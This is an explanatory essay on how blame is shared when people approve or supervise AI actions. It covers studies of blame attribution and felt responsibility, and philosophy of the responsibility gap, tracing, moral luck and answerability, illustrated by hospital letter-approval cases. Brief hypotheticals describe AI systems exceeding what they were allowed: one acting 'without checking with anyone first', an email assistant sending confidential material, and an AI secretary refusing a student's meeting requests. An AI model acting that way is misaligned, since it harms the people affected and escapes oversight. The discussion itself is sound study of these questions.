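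When participants reassigned the AI's share of the blame, at least part of it went to the user, the victim or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Much of this follows from scaling up the remaining shares in proportion. For example, if a participant gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, removing the AI and scaling up the others raises the user's share to 41%. One participant who started with these figures instead raised the user to 45% and the victim to 25%, and cut the company to 30%. In 26 of 95 answers, the company received less blame than scaling alone would have given it. Some of these shifts may only be participants changing their minds, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group answered the same question twice.

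One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". That participant might have judged the user very differently if the AI had asked and the user had clicked yes.

People don't always blame the human more than the AI. In one story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, and the person decided to do it by hacking banks. In another, the person gave the instruction and the AI decided to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever of the two did the hacking. An approver falls somewhere in between, since the AI chose the method and the approver allowed it.

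### Feeling less responsible

Other research has found that people feel less responsible when a machine does most of the deciding. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten short videos in which the drone got into trouble, for instance because of bad weather. After each one, they had seven seconds to choose a response or reject them all. The screen always listed six responses, but an AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last video, every response led to a crash.

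People with only one available response felt less responsible afterwards than people in any other group. Whether the others had two, four or six responses made no significant difference. The effect was large. By a standard calculation from the published figures, the number of responses accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers. Those with one response also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. However, they made better decisions than the other groups, so a company might accept their weaker sense of responsibility in exchange for fewer accidents.

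An approve button is a lot like having only one available response, which Faas and colleagues call a pseudo-choice. Participants in their study could refuse the one response, but refusing wouldn't save the drone, and they refused in fewer than 2% of all decisions.

The participants weren't drone experts and no real drone was at risk. The experiment varied the number of options but had no group that worked without the system. It therefore shows that people feel less responsible when they lose their last real choice, and a strict rule book might take away that choice just as easily as AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that AI itself makes people feel less responsible. It describes a study of self-driving cars in which drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the road.

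*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) helps explain why working with AI makes people feel less responsible but also leads them to accept a larger share of the responsibility. In its experiment, fifty people played a game in which they pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a ghost then moved that way to win or lose points. Participants estimated the time between these events. Psychologists use such estimates because people who feel that they caused something tend to remember it as happening sooner after their action than it really did.

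Participants underestimated the gap between pressing the key and hearing the computer, by about 42 milliseconds on average. They didn't underestimate the gap before the ghost moved, which suggests they had no immediate feeling of having moved it. But when Didion and colleagues asked them directly, those who had picked the direction mostly said they had caused the move. When the computer had picked at random, participants mostly said they hadn't caused it, even if they won points.

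So a person can feel little responsibility when she clicks and still conclude later that she caused the result. In the bank studies, people reflected on a mistake that had already come to light. Those studies also measured how people divided responsibility between themselves and an AI, whereas the drone study measured how responsible participants felt overall. Someone could assign herself 60 out of 100 points, with the rest going to the AI, and still feel less responsible than if she had done the work alone.

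None of these studies measured both things in the same people, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, approvers feel least responsible just before they click, when feeling responsible would make them check more carefully, and other people blame them afterwards.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually judge whether a person deserves blame by asking whether she had control over what she did and whether she knew, or should have known, what she was doing. In a typical version, from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a person is responsible for an act only if she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had suitable alternatives.

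Suppose three hospitals use an AI to write letters telling patients when to stop taking blood thinners before an operation. At each hospital, one letter gives a date that is too late. The patient arrives still taking the drug, and the surgeons have to postpone the operation by a month.

Ruth approves 30 letters a day at the first hospital. Her screen shows the date of the operation next to each letter, and comparing it with the date in the letter takes ten seconds. She approved a letter with the wrong date without comparing them because she wanted to go home early. Ruth deserves blame. She had control, since she could have corrected the letter. She didn't know that the date was wrong, but that is a poor excuse when she would have known if she had looked.

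At the second hospital, Colin compared the dates and found nothing wrong. But the hospital had brought the operation forward, and a fault had kept the new date out of the booking system. He had the same button as Ruth and no reason to use it differently, so he doesn't deserve blame. If he had clicked without checking the dates, he would deserve some blame for carelessness, but not for the postponed operation, because checking would not have prevented it.

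Joan approves 900 letters a day at the third hospital, where checking each one takes two minutes because she has to open the patient's record. She can check 210 in a seven-hour day, and she knew this when she took the job. The letter with the wrong date was one of the 690 she approved unread.

If we consider only the moment when Joan clicked, she had a much better excuse than Ruth. She didn't know the date was wrong, and she had no time to check every letter. She could have rejected all 690 unread letters, but then those patients would have received no instructions. A working reject button gives an approver little control if rejecting is as harmful as approving. But Joan did control which letters she read. She may be at fault if she checked the first 210 in the queue when she could have picked out the patients whose operations had recently moved.

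### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

Joan also agreed to do a job she knew she couldn't do properly. Philosophers use the word "tracing" for locating a person's fault in an earlier choice. The usual example is a driver who is too drunk to brake in time to avoid a pedestrian. He is still to blame, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving home.

Tracing blame to an earlier choice requires that the person had enough control and knowledge when she made it. Joan must have been able to foresee, at least roughly, that approving letters unread could harm a patient. If her manager told her that the hospital had tested the AI thoroughly and that her click was a formality, she had less reason to expect harm. If she turned down a similar job with 200 letters a day because this one paid more, the case for blaming her is strong.

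People who let an AI act without asking may also be unable to foresee what it will do. Suppose a user turned off permission prompts two years ago, when his assistant could only search the web. The provider has since given the assistant access to his email, and it sends a client something confidential. He chose to turn off the prompts, but he could hardly have foreseen this result, unless the provider told him about the change and he ignored the notice.

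How much blame Joan deserves also depends on what she did after taking the job. If she told her manager every month that she could read only 210 of the 900 letters, she deserves much less. If she signed a statement each evening that she had reviewed all 900, she was lying, even if every letter was correct.

Blame can't be traced back to Joan's decision to stay in the job if she had no real option to refuse. Suppose she had worked at the hospital for 20 years when it introduced the AI. Her workload rose from 150 letters a day to 900, and her manager said that anyone who didn't like it could leave. She is 58, her husband is ill, and there is no other employer within an hour's drive. She chose to stay, but not freely enough to deserve blame for every bad letter that followed.

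Pressure like this excuses some things more easily than others. The threat of losing her job might excuse Joan for approving letters with a small chance of delaying an operation, but it wouldn't excuse her for approving a letter she knew would kill someone. She could probably also have sent an email about the problem without much risk.

Her manager has a weaker excuse, because he set the number of letters and could have worked out as easily as she did that nobody can read 900 in a day. If we keep asking who made the earlier choice, we will often end up blaming whoever designed the job.

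### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to how people use it. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's staff didn't tell it to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame any of them, and he called this a responsibility gap.

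He briefly considered approval as a solution in a footnote about another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, he wrote, but if experts were available, nobody would need the machine. This overlooks that a hospital with plenty of experts may still want a program that lets each of them work faster. But he also pointed out that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. If a company adds an approver to a system like that, it can record who approved each action, but the approver can't prevent the errors.

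One reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. Joan's hospital can't predict which letter will be wrong, but it knows some will be. It can be at fault for doing nothing about this, just as a restaurant that never cleans its kitchen can be at fault without knowing which customer will fall ill.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further, arguing that AI leads to "responsibility abundance" instead of a gap. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a paper about people who give AI agents standing instructions. They reject the view that more responsibility for one person leaves less for the others. An AI's user and its provider may each owe a full explanation for the same harm. Blame seems to work this way too. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, neither is less to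 blame because the other helped. Likewise, Joan's manager is no less to blame because Joan was the one who clicked. This is also a reason to be wary of experiments that make people divide 100 points.

The Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) raises the fair question of whether a responsibility gap would be so bad. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Suppose that Colin, his hospital and the makers of the booking system had all taken good care, but a rare fault had still kept the new date off his screen. The patient's delay would then be an accident, and it would be wrong to blame Colin just so that somebody is blamed.

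### Agreeing to take the blame

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a person can close the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Before an army used robots that choose their own goals, a senior commander would publicly accept the blame for whatever the robots did. Champagne and Tonkens think this is fair because the commander would know the risk and be free to refuse. If nobody were willing to do this, the army shouldn't use the robots.

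The proposal would give the commander a strong reason to test the robots first. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extends the proposal to all robots.

Kiener objects that a person who has done nothing wrong can't make herself a fitting target of blame by announcing that she accepts it. In their 2023 paper, Champagne and Tonkens quote this objection and reply that the signer is more than a bystander, because the robot would never have acted without her signature. But many innocent people do something that a later harm depends on, such as the electrician who wired the building where the robot was made.

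The signer might still be at fault. If she switched on a robot she knew was dangerous, she deserves blame for that choice, and her signature helps prove she knew the risk. But if the robot was well tested and the risk was worth taking, she did nothing wrong, and signing doesn't make her blameworthy.

An approver's signature can create duties that don't depend on blame. If someone guarantees a friend's loan and the friend doesn't pay, the guarantor owes the bank the money, although nobody thinks she behaved badly. Kiener (2025) develops the idea that "taking responsibility" is a power to change what one owes to others, much as consent changes what others may do.

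Few approvers would meet Champagne and Tonkens's conditions. They had in mind a powerful official who understands the risk and gets prestige in return. An approver may have clicked through terms that made her responsible for everything her assistant does, or have a job description that says the same. Champagne and Tonkens distinguish a "blank cheque" from a "framing", in which other people decide in advance that someone will answer for the harm. An approver's job looks more like a framing if she couldn't turn it down. In their 2013 paper, they accept that someone forced to sign would not be liable, and say that whoever forced her arguably would be.

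### Two careless clicks

Suppose Ruth has a colleague, Neil, who also approved 30 letters that day without looking at the dates. All of his letters happened to be right. He was as careless as she was, but only her patient had to wait another month. Most people would blame Ruth more, even though the only difference is which letters each of them was given.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made it famous in the 1970s. A standard example is two careless drivers, only one of whom encounters a child in the road.

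There is a strong argument for blaming Ruth and Neil equally. They knew the same things and made the same choice, and neither could tell which letters were wrong. But it also seems strange to tell the patient that Ruth is no more to blame than Neil. A common compromise is that Neil is to blame only for carelessness, while Ruth is to blame for carelessness and the delay, but that this doesn't make her a worse person or employee.

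Hospitals and other employers often judge approvers by outcomes that depend on luck. If one letter in 1,000 is wrong, someone who approves 30 a day without reading them will send out a bad one about every 33 working days. Until then, her manager may well praise her for her speed. If he disciplines her only after a patient complains, he is punishing her for something he had rewarded. It would be fairer to Ruth and Neil if he found out, before anything went wrong, how each of them reviews letters.

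People who give an AI standing instructions face a different kind of luck. Baum and colleagues point out that they depend on whether their instructions happen to cover the situations that come up. Two managers could write equally sensible instructions for an assistant that answers their email, and only one might get a request that neither had thought of.

### Owing an explanation or a remedy

Even if Ruth is no more blameworthy than Neil, she owes her patient an apology and an explanation, and Neil doesn't. Baum and colleagues distinguish being blameworthy from being answerable. A person is answerable when others can rightly ask her to explain herself. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Over a week, it turns down so many of a student's meeting requests that the student gets no supervision. The student is entitled to an explanation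 from the head, whether or not the head did anything wrong.

She might justify what happened by showing that the secretary was right to put other commitments first. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that the student should have got the meetings but showing that she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame.

Baum and colleagues call this strict answerability because, like strict liability in law, it doesn't depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against such harms. The head of the group couldn't have foreseen each refusal, but she wrote the secretary's instructions and could have reviewed its decisions every week.

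This reply works well for someone who sets up an AI and can change how it behaves, but less well for Colin, who had no say in how the booking system worked. He can tell the patient what his screen showed, but he can't explain why the date was wrong. The hospital or its software supplier would have to do that, and it would be unfair to let Colin's name on the letter replace their explanation.

Baum and colleagues leave open the question of compensation. The hospital could owe the patient an early new date for the operation, and perhaps some money, even if nobody there deserves blame. It can provide these before deciding whether to discipline anyone. Separating the two decisions would probably also help the hospital find the fault, because Colin has less reason to hide what happened if he can describe it without accepting the blame.
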